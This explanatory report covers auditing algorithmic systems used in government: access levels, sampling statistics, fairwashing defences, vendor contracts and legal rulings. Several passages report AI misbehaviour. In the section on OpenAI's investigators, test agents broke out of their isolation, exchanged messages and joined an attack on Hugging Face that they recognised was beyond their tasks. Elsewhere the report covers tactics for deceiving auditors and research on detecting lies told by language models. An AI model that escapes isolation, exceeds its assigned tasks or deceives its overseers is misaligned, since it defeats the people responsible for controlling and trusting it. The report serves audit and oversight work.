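Researchers usually distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some further information, such as raw scores, logs or settings. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's internals, including code, weights and intermediate calculations. Many audits of government systems start with less than black-box access, because the auditor has only documents or a file of past decisions.

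| Access | Question it can settle | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | Did the agency plan to use a forbidden variable, or skip a required test? | Whether the papers match the running system |
| Past decisions only | Did one group fare worse than another? | Why, and what the model would have done with a different input |
| Black-box | Does changing one input, such as nationality, change the answer? | Rare faults; whether the public gets the same answers |
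| Grey-box | Did the version or the cut-off score change, and when? | How the model arrives at a score |
| White-box | Where is the coding error? Does the formula contain the variable? | Whether this copy is the one in use; what staff do with the score |

In practice, access is often patchy. An investigator may have the weights without the training data, or the logs without the instructions the model received, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) point out in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*.

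### Four audit questions

An auditor can find out whether a system treats groups unequally from records of past decisions, if they include each person's outcome and group. Finding out whether citizenship changed a particular claimant's score requires black-box access, because the auditor has to submit the claimant's case twice, changing only the citizenship.

The same paired test can show that a model uses a forbidden variable, since changing only that variable changes the score. An unchanged score doesn't rule out its use, because the variable may still matter for other claims, perhaps only those of single parents, so the auditor needs many varied pairs. The test also misses other variables that stand in for the forbidden one. For example, a model that penalises certain postcodes will give the same score to two claims that differ only in the claimant's country of birth, even if most people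 in those postcodes were born abroad.

An auditor can examine a simple model more quickly by reading its formula, as the Dutch data protection authority did when it obtained the scorecards for the childcare benefits model.

A coding error is harder to find without access to the code. Suppose a model should multiply monthly income by 12, but a programmer typed 52 for people paid in a foreign currency. Anyone who reads that line of code will see the 52, but the design documents will show the correct 12, and black-box tests will expose the error only if they include such a claim. If one claim in 10,000 is affected, a thousand random tests have about a 10% chance of including one.

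The last question is whether the model has changed since the audit, because the result applies only to the version the auditor tested. With black-box access, the auditor can rerun a fixed set of inputs every month. Different answers suggest a change, although language models can vary their answers without one. Identical answers are weaker evidence that the model is unchanged, because an update may affect only other inputs. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list reliable proof of a model's version as an unsolved problem for investigators with black-box access, because vendors can update a model without announcing it.

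Access to the model file makes it easier to check that the model in service is the one that was audited. The auditor can compute a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and later compare it with the fingerprint of the file in service. Remote attestation goes further by using secure hardware to produce signed evidence of the software it is running. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies this method to decisions on public grants, and acknowledges that the resulting audit trail does not show the absence of discrimination.

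### Measuring a gap between groups

The usual first measure of unequal treatment is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' average predictions or selection rates. If a model flags a share p₁ of one group and p₀ of another, the gap is p₁ − p₀.

Suppose a model flags 15% of foreign-born claimants and 10% of others for a fraud check. The gap is 5 percentage points, but it comes from a sample, and another sample would give a somewhat different figure. For random samples of n₁ and n₀ people, the 95% margin of error is approximately

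1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ ).

| Cases per group | Number flagged | Margin | Plausible range for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 and 10 | about 9 points | −4 to 14 points |
| 2,000 | 300 and 200 | about 2 points | 3 to 7 points |

With 100 cases per group, the range includes zero, so the auditor has not established a gap. A sample of 2,000 per group does establish one, because the range is then entirely above zero. To have an 80% chance of establishing a true gap of this size, an auditor needs about 680 cases per group.

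The margin of error depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. If the auditor has 3,900 claims from people born in the country but only 100 from people born abroad, the margin is about 7 percentage points.

The verdict also depends on what the auditor presumes. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares the starting hypothesis of a statistical test to a legal presumption. Suppose the rules allow a gap of up to 10 points. If the auditor presumes that the model complies, 100 cases per group are too few to show otherwise, and the model passes. If the agency has to prove compliance, the model fails on the same data, because a gap of 14 points remains plausible. Requiring the agency to prove compliance seems fairer for systems that can stop someone's income, since the agency, unlike the claimant, can supply more cases.

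Gaps close to the permitted limit are the hardest to judge. If the limit in the example were 5 points, even 2,000 cases per group would not be enough to tell whether the gap exceeded it.

A gap gives the auditor grounds to demand an explanation and to compare otherwise similar claims, but it does not alone prove unlawful discrimination. Foreign-born claimants may, for example, change jobs more often, so more of their claims contain income discrepancies that any reasonable check would pick up. EU equality law can also permit a neutral rule that disadvantages one group if the rule pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

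A small gap doesn't show that a model is fair either. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) tested several models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. One was trained to select men and women at equal rates, and its selection rates differed by only 0.4 points. But among people who did earn more than $50,000, the share the model correctly identified differed by 32 points between men and women. In a fraud system, the comparable check is whether honest claimants in each group are equally likely to be flagged, which requires knowing who was honest.

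### Auditing from past decisions alone

The largest recent example from a public body is an audit of Barcelona Activa, the city's employment service. The agency's analysts search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial platform, and draw up shortlists for employers. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) analysed about 497,000 records from 2017 to 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. Neither the agency nor the auditors had access to the vendor's matching logic or any fairness tests it had run.

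Overall, the system looked fair to women, who made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired. The breakdown was less reassuring:

- For full-time jobs, 9.0% of women reached a shortlist, against 11.9% of men.
- For mid-salary jobs, the figures were 7.4% and 9.5%.
- People aged 55 and over, 15.6% of the city's workforce, were missing from the data altogether.

The mid-salary gap is only two points, so it would pass a rule that tolerated five. But the ratio of the selection rates is 0.786, which fails the American four-fifths benchmark, under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. An auditor should therefore choose the measure before seeing the results.

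The audit could not determine the cause of these differences. They could have come from the mix of candidates, the platform's filters or the analysts' choices, and nobody had recorded which search terms the analysts used or which profiles the platform left out. The older candidates may never have registered, or someone may have removed them when cleaning the data. About a quarter of the records did not give the candidate's gender. Galdón-Clavell treats the finding on non-binary candidates as only indicative because it rests on 285 records.

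Past decisions can also offer clues about which variables a model relies on. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) fits a statistical model that predicts a system's decisions from the available facts about a case. A fact counts as important if knowing it substantially changes the prediction. The popular explanation tools SHAP and LIME instead alter the inputs and watch the output, so they need black-box access and, by default, 500 or 5,000 extra queries per decision.

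Those altered inputs also make SHAP and LIME easier to fool. Rawal and colleagues built models that used race or gender to decide real cases but not cases they detected as artificial. Their own explanation method ranked race or gender as the most important variable in more than 89% of explanations in each of ten experiments, and in every explanation in six of them. SHAP and LIME did so in at most 5% of explanations in nine of the ten experiments.

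They also repeated an audit of Amazon's product rankings by the news organisation The Markup, using only listings collected from the site. Auditors who can't access a model usually train a second one to mimic it and explain that instead, but equally accurate mimics gave different explanations. By applying their method directly to the recorded rankings, they found that it mattered whether Amazon itself sold the product, which the earlier analysis had missed.

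The method measures what predicts a decision, which may differ from what causes it. If foreign-born claimants tend to have irregular incomes, country of birth may predict a model's scores even if the model doesn't use it as an input. This result justifies a paired test or examining the formula, but it doesn't prove that the model uses a forbidden variable. The auditor also needs to know which group each person belongs to, and benefit files often omit ethnicity.

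### When the auditor gets better answers than the public

An agency or vendor that can recognise the auditor's queries can give the auditor fairer results than it gives the public. Researchers call this fairwashing. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, which polluted less during emissions tests than on the road.

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite a case that Reuters uncovered in 2025. Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public ad library, then ran the same searches and deleted what they turned up. This made the platform look cleaner to the regulators and spared Meta from having to check all its advertisers.

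An audited party can hide a gap with very few false answers. Godinot and colleagues show that the minimum number is the excess over the permitted gap multiplied by the size of the smaller group. With 400 test cases split evenly between two groups, changing two answers hides one percentage point. In the fraud example, suppose the permitted gap is 2 points and the auditor tests 2,000 claims per group. The vendor has to hide 3 points, and 3% of 2,000 is 60. If it reports 60 flagged foreign-born claimants as not flagged, that group's rate falls from 15% to 12% and the model passes, with only 1.5% of the 4,000 answers false.

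The best defence is for the auditor to include some real people's claims for which it already knows the live system's decisions, and to check the answers against those decisions. If a share s of all answers is false, the probability that k such checks expose at least one false answer is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. With 1.5% false answers, 50 checks catch the vendor about half the time and 200 about 95% of the time.

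This calculation assumes that the vendor can't tell which claims are check cases. An agency could look up its own past decisions and answer those claims honestly, so the auditor should get some check cases from other sources, such as decision letters that claimants have kept. The auditor can also follow new claims through the ordinary process and then submit copies for testing.

Live and test answers can also differ for innocent reasons, such as a correction to the claimant's file or an official overruling the score. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) shows that an imperfect second source is still useful if the auditor knows how often the two sources would disagree when the company is honest. The researchers simulated a company whose income model was heavily biased against women. By changing 32% of women's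 unfavourable answers, the company could appear fair to an auditor who saw only the official test interface. An auditor who used 127 of 750 queries to compare that interface with the public one detected the deception 70% of the time, despite having to guess gender from first names.

The audited party must not supply the expected rate of honest disagreement, because it could set the rate high enough to hide deception. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also recommend separate verdicts on unfairness and manipulation, because each calls for a different legal response.

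Other defences make cheating harder. In the protocol that Godinot and colleagues propose, the audited party answers many more cases than the auditor needs, and encryption lets the auditor retrieve some of the answers without revealing which. To hide a gap, the audited party then has to falsify many more answers, so check cases are more likely to expose the falsification. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) notes that manipulation is easier for a party that sees all the queries before answering, so a simpler precaution is to send them in small batches.

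These defences assume an honest auditor. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) examines collusion between an auditor and the audited company, and notes that a cryptographic proof can confirm a calculation without showing that the auditor entered the model's real answers. This is one more reason not to let the agency choose the expert.

When the system an auditor tests differs from the one a government agency uses, the cause is probably more often an ordinary fault than fraud. The test environment may run last year's version or use cleaner data than the live system. Checks against live decisions also catch these faults, which the auditor needs to know about whether or not anyone meant to deceive.

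### Access, queries and computing power compared

An auditor can strengthen an audit by getting more access to the model, running more queries, or using more computing power to analyse the answers. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho varied all three together. Their simulated auditor was a neural network trained on examples with known answers. Its access ranged from the audited model's final output, to raw scores or word probabilities, to the hidden layers, which contain the intermediate steps of the model's calculation. They used the size of the auditing network to represent computing power.

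| Task | Models audited | Queries | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the demographic parity gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | Queries and computing power |
| Detect a manipulated answer | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | Access |
| Detect a lie | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 per model | Access to one hidden layer |

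For the parity gap, more queries cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points when the auditing network was reasonably large. A larger network cut it by 2 to 10 points, while deeper access cut it by only 1 to 3. The small gain from deeper access makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which already contain the information the auditor needs.

To manipulate an answer, the developer reported the model's response to a similar case with the opposite outcome. Goyal and colleagues scored detection on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5, however many queries it made. Access to raw scores added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. Together, these gains bring the score to about 0.7, so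 even deep access left much of the manipulation undetected in a typical setting, although the best combinations did better.

This result fits the work on live decisions. The simulated auditor had no independent record of how the model treated real cases, so it had to look for inconsistencies inside the model. An auditor with such a record can detect some manipulation from outputs alone.

The lie detector tested whether a language model's reply was a deliberate falsehood. With 3,000 transcripts and no access to the model's hidden layers, it scored 0.90. With access to one hidden layer, it scored 0.92 on 100 transcripts and 0.98 on 3,000. Deeper layers added little. But the detector was trained on models instructed to lie. On other kinds of lie, its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 even with full access and the most data, and on one kind it was close to chance.

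More access can also reduce the number of queries that an audit needs. Pitsiorlas and colleagues let a simulated auditor stop once it had enough evidence that a model's fairness gap was above or below 5 points. When the true gap was 9 points, the auditor needed on average about 2,350 queries if it saw only decisions, about 2,160 if it saw scores, and about 710 if it saw the raw numbers from which the model calculates the scores. When the gap was 17 points, these figures fell to 191, 94 and 77. Richer outputs therefore help most when the number of queries is limited. However, an auditor who finds a gap in scores still has to confirm that it affects decisions about who gets flagged. For a stricter measure of fairness, with true gaps of about 8 points, most audits ended without a verdict at every level of access.

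Several differences limit how far the results of Goyal and colleagues apply to a real agency. Their small classifiers used five input features and artificial data, whereas a benefits model may have dozens of indicators, missing values and years of changes. To estimate gaps, they trained the auditing network on more than a thousand models whose true gaps they knew. An auditor with a single benefits model has no such training set and would normally calculate the gap directly from a sample. The lie detection task used full-size language models, but on benchmark transcripts rather than conversations with the public.

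The experiments also left out documents, logs and training data, which often decide the outcome of government audits. The numbers are therefore of little use to a benefits office. The broad pattern is more likely to hold because it follows from what each task measures. Auditors can see rates in the outputs, but a plausible false answer looks just like a true one.

### How much access is enough

In 2024, researchers were already arguing over how much access auditors need. Cen and Alur thought every auditor should have at least black-box access, because it provides evidence of how the system actually behaves, works for any type of model and does not expose trade secrets. They accepted that it would not always be enough, but thought auditors often did not need full access to the development process.

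Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) took a stronger position in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They argued that auditors who can only query a system cannot test every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter and will miss rare failures. They also argued that these auditors cannot examine parts of the system separately, and that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the answers. They wanted auditors to have access to the model's internals, and to documents, training data and deployment details, which they call "outside-the-box" access.

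The newer results support each side on different questions. Black-box access is enough to measure how often a system selects each group, and the Barcelona audit shows that past records can be enough without any access to the model. Godinot and colleagues have strengthened the warning about adjusted answers by showing how few changes are needed to cheat. Rare coding errors also remain a strong reason to read the code. The case for always requiring white-box access is weaker for government systems than for the large general-purpose models that much of the 2024 debate concerned, because a fraud score has a narrow task and leaves a record of every decision.

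White-box evidence also requires people who can interpret it. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a language model write audit reports on 60 policy texts, using different kinds of supporting evidence. Reports that drew on another model's internals cited about ten pieces of evidence, compared with about four in reports that relied on the text, but reviewers found their claims less well grounded. When Yoo supplied internal evidence from the wrong case, 39 of the 60 reports were still mostly right about the policy but badly misused that evidence. The study used small models and tested only the reading of policy texts, so it is weak evidence about how expert human auditors would perform, but it suggests that technical detail can make a report look better supported than it is.

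For most government systems, an auditor can start with modest access and ask for more when a result demands it, much as the EU's AI Act requires for source code. For a benefit fraud score, a first request could cover:

- two years of claims, with the inputs, the score, the model version and the outcome of any check;
- a lawful way to link those claims to the groups that the audit concerns;
- a means of submitting test claims to the current version;
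- the hash of the model file in service;
- the formula itself, if the model is simple enough to read.

The auditor would use the past claims to measure the gap, paired test claims to look for forbidden variables, and live decisions to check the test answers. It would ask for the full code or weights if similar claims got unexplained scores, if test and live answers disagreed more often than corrections and overrides could explain, or if the agency couldn't show which version it was running.

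## Getting access to a model that a private company owns

An auditor who asks an agency for a formula, a test copy or the hash of a model file may learn that the agency has none of them, because a company owns the model and the agency bought only the right to use it.

For *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit assessed one algorithm at each of nine organisations against a set of basic requirements. Three met all the requirements: one used to decide whether drivers are medically fit, one that matches traffic fines to number plates and one that checks benefit payments. The other six fell short. The Court had looked for algorithms with a large impact or a high risk, so these proportions do not describe Dutch government as a whole.

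One of the six algorithms judges the quality of passport photographs for the National Office for Identity Data. The office had outsourced the algorithm's development and management, and could not independently verify that it judged photographs correctly. The Court warned that this could lead to discrimination, for example if the algorithm rejected good photographs of people with dark skin more often. The migration directorate at the justice ministry had also outsourced its algorithm. Neither body had made agreements about who was responsible for what.

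The identity office could have learned a lot about the algorithm without seeing any code. It needed a few thousand photographs that trained staff had already accepted, a way to run them through the algorithm, and a count of the wrong rejections in each group. But a supplier with no contractual duty to help with such a test can refuse or charge heavily for it.

Some failures had causes other than outsourcing. The police system that forecasts where incidents are likely had no check for bias, and six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. Still, an agency can fix its own access lists at any time, but it needs the vendor's cooperation to examine the vendor's model.

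### Trade secrets

Vendors give several reasons for refusing auditors access, but most are better arguments against publication than against disclosure to an auditor who must keep the information confidential. Trade secrets are the clearest case. EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A vendor that shows its formula to an auditor under a duty of confidentiality is still taking such steps.

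The leading European decision is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, which sells credit assessments, had automatically rated her creditworthiness as too low. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic behind the rating. The company replied that it did not have to add to what it had already told her, because of trade secrets. The information it had given her contradicted the low rating, since it showed her to have very good credit.

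The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. The explanation did not have to include the algorithm, because a complex formula would not be an intelligible explanation. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. An expert in the case had wanted her to receive much more, including the formula and a year of scores that the company had calculated with the same rule, so that she could check the explanation.

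The second part of the judgment is more useful to auditors. If a company believes that the information it owes someone contains trade secrets or other people's data, it can no longer decide for itself whether to withhold it. It must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret.

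The ruling concerns an individual's right to an explanation of a fully automated decision, and it gives a national audit office no new power. It also binds the controller, which is normally the benefits office rather than the vendor. The benefits office can therefore argue in negotiations with the vendor that it cannot lawfully use a system whose decisions it is unable to explain.

### Copyright and security

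Spain's Supreme Court dealt with two more objections in a case about BOSCO, a program that electricity suppliers use to check whether a household qualifies for a discount for vulnerable consumers. The supplier enters the applicant's details, and the program reports that the household qualifies, that it doesn't (without giving reasons), or that the check could not be completed.

Civio, a Spanish foundation that monitors public institutions, first demanded BOSCO's source code in 2018 (Civio, 2025). It told the courts that BOSCO wrongly turned down widows and required a form of consent from large families that the rules did not mention. Spain's transparency council granted access to the technical specification and test results but not to the code, and two courts upheld the refusal. The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025) overturned those decisions in September 2025 and ordered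 the state to provide the code.

On copyright, the judges accepted that the state owned the program but held that the risk of unauthorised use alone could not justify refusing access. Copyright exists largely to reward creators and help them recover their investment, which matters little when a public body has written a program to perform a public duty. The judges also suggested ways to reduce the risk, such as a ban on circulating the code, a signed promise to use it only for a stated purpose and a duty of confidentiality.

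The security objection had more evidence behind it. An official had testified that attackers could study the code for unknown flaws and use them to reach connected tax and social security databases. The Supreme Court could not reopen the lower courts' findings of fact, and it did not deny that disclosure makes a program's flaws more dangerous. But it reasoned that this is true of any program, so refusing disclosure on that ground alone would abolish the right to see code. The judges added that outside scrutiny can also reveal flaws early, and that Spain had itself published the code of its COVID-19 contact-tracing app.

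A private vendor could fairly answer that the copyright reasoning doesn't fit its case, because it invested its own money and has competitors. The security reasoning applies better to vendors. A vendor should have to name the specific weakness or database it is worried about, and an auditor can often address the concern by reading the code on a machine with no network connection.

The Tribunal Supremo remarked that transparency was particularly important because Spain had no independent authority to ensure that such programs worked correctly. Where a capable audit body exists, a vendor can use this remark to argue that the public has less need to see the code. That would be reasonable if the audit body gets the access that the public gives up. Neither judgment decides whether a private vendor must open its source code to an auditor. The BOSCO dispute also took seven years, longer than many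 systems stay in use.

### Personal data, contract terms and trade agreements

Vendors also object that an audit could expose other people's personal data. This objection failed in the BOSCO case because the code contained no personal data, and a simple scoring formula usually won't contain any either. A language model, however, can reproduce parts of the text it learned from. Goyal and colleagues note that people have extracted training data from models just by sending queries. If a vendor has trained a model on real case files, the concern is serious, but it affects how the audit should be done more than whether the auditor has a right to do it. The auditor can work on the agency's own machines, use invented claims, or replace names with codes. A data protection authority already has a legal right to see personal data.

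An agency and a vendor cannot override an auditor's statutory powers by putting a confidentiality clause in their contract, and well-drafted clauses make an exception for disclosures that the law requires. Gaps in the contract matter more, such as the lack of a right to the vendor's test results. Standard terms for online services may also forbid systematic testing, so the agency should get a written exemption before the auditor begins.

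Several trade agreements bar governments from requiring foreign companies to hand over source code, which gives those companies another ground for objecting to an audit. In the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, this ban applies to demands made as a condition of importing, selling or using software. The agreement expressly allows a regulatory body or court to obtain code for a specific investigation or inspection, with safeguards against disclosure.

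The agreement between the EU and the UK is less convenient because its exceptions cover courts, competition authorities and some orders that protect users' safety online, but do not mention audit offices or data protection authorities. Those two would probably have to rely on the treaty's general exceptions, which include one for protecting privacy. However, the clause concerns source code, so it does not prevent a regulator from testing a system. It also exempts access that a company grants voluntarily, such as in public procurement, so a government can avoid arguing over the exceptions by putting access to the code in the contract.

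### Arrangements for giving access

The best time to secure access is before the agency signs, while the vendor still wants the sale. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends building audit requirements into public procurement, with the strictest ones for high-stakes fields such as health and defence. For a system that decides on benefits, a contract could provide that:

1. the audit body may use the audit clauses directly, without asking the agency to enforce them;
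2. the vendor gives the audit body its documentation, its test results and a working test copy within ten working days;
3. the vendor keeps every version that has been in service, with its settings, for five years, including after the contract ends;
4. every subcontractor accepts the same terms;
5. the vendor may point out trade secrets in a draft report but may not veto publication;
6. if the vendor refuses access, the agency may withhold payment and end the contract without a penalty.

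The last clause is weaker the more the agency depends on the system. When the Dutch Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets, the Netherlands Court of Audit found that stopping also carried risks, because staff had more to do by hand and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. A small town has little influence over a large vendor and may do better to buy jointly with others. New clauses do not change contracts already in force, so an audit body should know when the contracts for the riskiest systems come up for renewal.

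The simplest way to use a right of access is to visit the vendor. Auditors read code and documents on the company's machines and question the engineers who wrote them, and no copy leaves the building. However, the vendor controls what is on the machine and how long the auditors may stay. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests letting only some of the team see the most sensitive material, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The rest of the team then has to rely on what those colleagues report. The agreement must not stop a public auditor from reporting a breach of the law.

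An isolated review room shifts some of that control to the auditors. American patent lawsuits have long used a version of it, in which the other side's experts read source code on a computer without a network connection. For an audit, the vendor installs the code and model on such a computer at a neutral site, and the auditors run their own tests and take away only notes and results. Somebody has to check those notes for trade secrets. If the vendor checks them, it can delay the audit, so a neutral person should settle disputes within a few days. The room lacks the agency's live data and the other programs that feed the model, and it is likely to have far less hardware than the largest language models need.

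A test interface is cheaper and can stay open all year. The auditor gets black-box access, sending claims over a network and receiving scores as the agency does. Vendors have some reason for caution here too because, as Goyal and colleagues point out, people can use query access to work out a model's characteristics or train a copy. Vendors therefore like to limit the number of queries, which can ruin an audit. An auditor who needs about 680 claims from each of two groups to establish a five-point gap would take three months at 500 queries a month. A ban on using the answers for anything except the audit protects the vendor better than a query limit does.

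Agencies that fear a vendor may go bankrupt sometimes have the vendor deposit its source code with a third party, an arrangement known as escrow. The third party releases the code when an event named in the contract occurs, so escrow helps an auditor only if the contract names an audit as one of those events. The usual weakness is an outdated or incomplete deposit, so the third party should build a working program from each new deposit and compare it with the version in service. Even a complete deposit of code will lack the training data and logs unless the contract requires them.

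When an auditor tests a copy of a model, cryptography can help show whether it is the same model that scores claimants. The vendor discloses the hash of the model file, and under remote attestation a secure chip in the live system signs the hash of whatever it loads. The auditor can then compare the two hashes. The vendor can also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a particular score came from the model it has committed to, without revealing the model, but producing the proof takes far more computing power than calculating the score. Both methods establish only which model ran. If the hash covers the model file but not the cut-off score, someone can lower the cut-off and send twice as many claimants for a check, and neither method will detect the change.

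These arrangements work best together. For a vendor's benefit fraud score, a sensible minimum would be a contract clause, a test interface and a signed hash, with a review room available if the tests produce results the auditor cannot explain.

### General-purpose models on the developer's servers

A benefits office that uses a large language model to summarise claimants' letters usually does so over the internet. The office sends each letter with an instruction to the model's developer, which runs the model on its own servers and returns a summary. Often the office instead buys a letter-handling product from another company that built it on the developer's model. The office's contract is then with that company, and its audit clauses don't cover the developer unless the company has obtained the same promises from the developer.

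The developer can replace the model without changing the product's name, alter the filters around it or retire a version. The office may notice only that summaries have become shorter. If the new version more often omits a claimant's mention of illness, officials will make decisions using worse information, while last year's audit still describes the system as accurate. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and proposes that findings lapse automatically when one of their main assumptions no longer holds.

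An agency can reduce the problem by choosing a dated version of the model, if the developer offers one, and by recording the version, the instruction and the settings with every summary. Rerunning a fixed set of inputs can reveal unannounced changes, once the auditor knows how much the answers vary when the model has not changed. For example, an auditor might run 500 sample letters several times through a model that sorts them into urgent and ordinary, and find in the first week that about 1% of them, or five letters, are sorted differently from one run to the next. A month later, six or seven differences would not show that the model had changed, but 20 would be very unlikely to occur by chance, and the auditor should ask the developer what has changed.

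The developer will eventually withdraw the dated version. Before switching, the agency should run the old and new versions side by side on real letters, and the auditor should see the comparison. This testing takes a few weeks, so the contract must require several months' notice of the withdrawal.

Alternatively, the agency can use a model whose weights the developer has published and run it on its own computers. The version changes only when the agency changes it, and an auditor can examine the weights without anyone's permission. The agency has to pay for the hardware and staff, and it may have to accept a less capable model. Published weights also reveal little about the training data. For a task such as sorting letters, where a slightly weaker model may be good enough, the added control probably outweighs these drawbacks.

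### What OpenAI's outside investigators could see

When no contract or law gives outsiders a right of access, they must negotiate it. The best-documented recent case involves a developer rather than a government system, but an auditor might be offered similar terms. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, an online repository of models and datasets. OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

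OpenAI then let in three researchers: two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes the terms in unusual detail. The researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, covering the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed.

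| Subject | What the investigators got | What they did not get |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days on the premises, after an initial plan of two | More time to read the evidence themselves |
| Period | 26 June to 13 July 2026 | Earlier incidents in training; the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems |
| Evidence | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning; more than 70,000 messages and files | Direct access to OpenAI's data systems |
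| Models | Heavy use of GPT-5.6 Sol, a lesser participant | Any queries to the main model |
| People | Conversations with nine researchers | A mandate to assess safeguards or OpenAI's own investigation |
| Publication | The right to describe the scope and terms | Control over redactions of non-public information |

This was far more than outsiders usually see, and it allowed the investigators to establish that around 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They also learned from the transcripts that agents had joined despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

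The return visits mattered a great deal because the investigators' first set of transcripts was incomplete. It held about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. The investigators reported the gap, and OpenAI gave them a further 1,196, which partly overlapped with the first set and covered the agents that had used the main message board. To check whether any were still missing, the investigators chose 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript behind each. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. An auditor of a benefits office could do the same by picking 100 decision letters and tracing each to the system's logs.

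The main model, an internal research prototype, accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could therefore read what the model had done but could not test it in a slightly different situation. They had so much text to read that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, using roughly $400,000 of credits that OpenAI supplied. Wijk and colleagues admit that they cannot rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol misled them, since it had taken part in the incident.

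They accepted no payment, and they state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. But they also acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their judgements during drafting and redaction. Any auditor who depends on an invitation will feel the same pressure, even when both sides are honest.

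The agreed scope left out why OpenAI's safeguards had failed, which a regulator would probably ask first. The only public account of that is the company's own, in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, although OpenAI engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. METR itself thinks a thorough investigation should establish which safeguards were active, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

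Some readers on the forum LessWrong were scathing about *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. One said the report was not independent in any sense, because OpenAI could redact it and could refuse access next time, and suggested legislation to compel investigations of serious incidents. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back. The first reader goes too far, because the investigators reached their own conclusions and published unflattering ones. But OpenAI decided which period they could examine, and they could ask only questions that it agreed to. A public audit body should not accept such terms if it has any alternative.

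No law gave the investigators a right of access to the model. Goyal and colleagues explain that the breach did not even trigger California's reporting duty for frontier developers, which covers a narrow class of incidents that involve death, injury or catastrophic risk and occur outside evaluations.

### Subpoenas and evaluators inside companies

A regulator with compulsory powers can demand information that a company would rather not disclose. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar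 demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

The FTC did not need new legislation for this, because it already has the power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices. It also does not depend on a company's goodwill for future access. But a subpoena produces documents and testimony, not a working model, and the recipient can contest it in court. Under its mandate, the FTC can ask whether a company misled its customers about safety, but an error in a state agency's benefit decisions would concern it only if the vendor had made false claims about the product. The public may learn little until the FTC brings a case or closes the investigation, whereas the OpenAI investigators published within two months of the breach.

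Some American proposals would give the government a permanent presence inside the companies. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), Congress had three major bills or drafts on frontier AI as of 4 December 2026, none of them law. One, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also called for evaluators inside the laboratories in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

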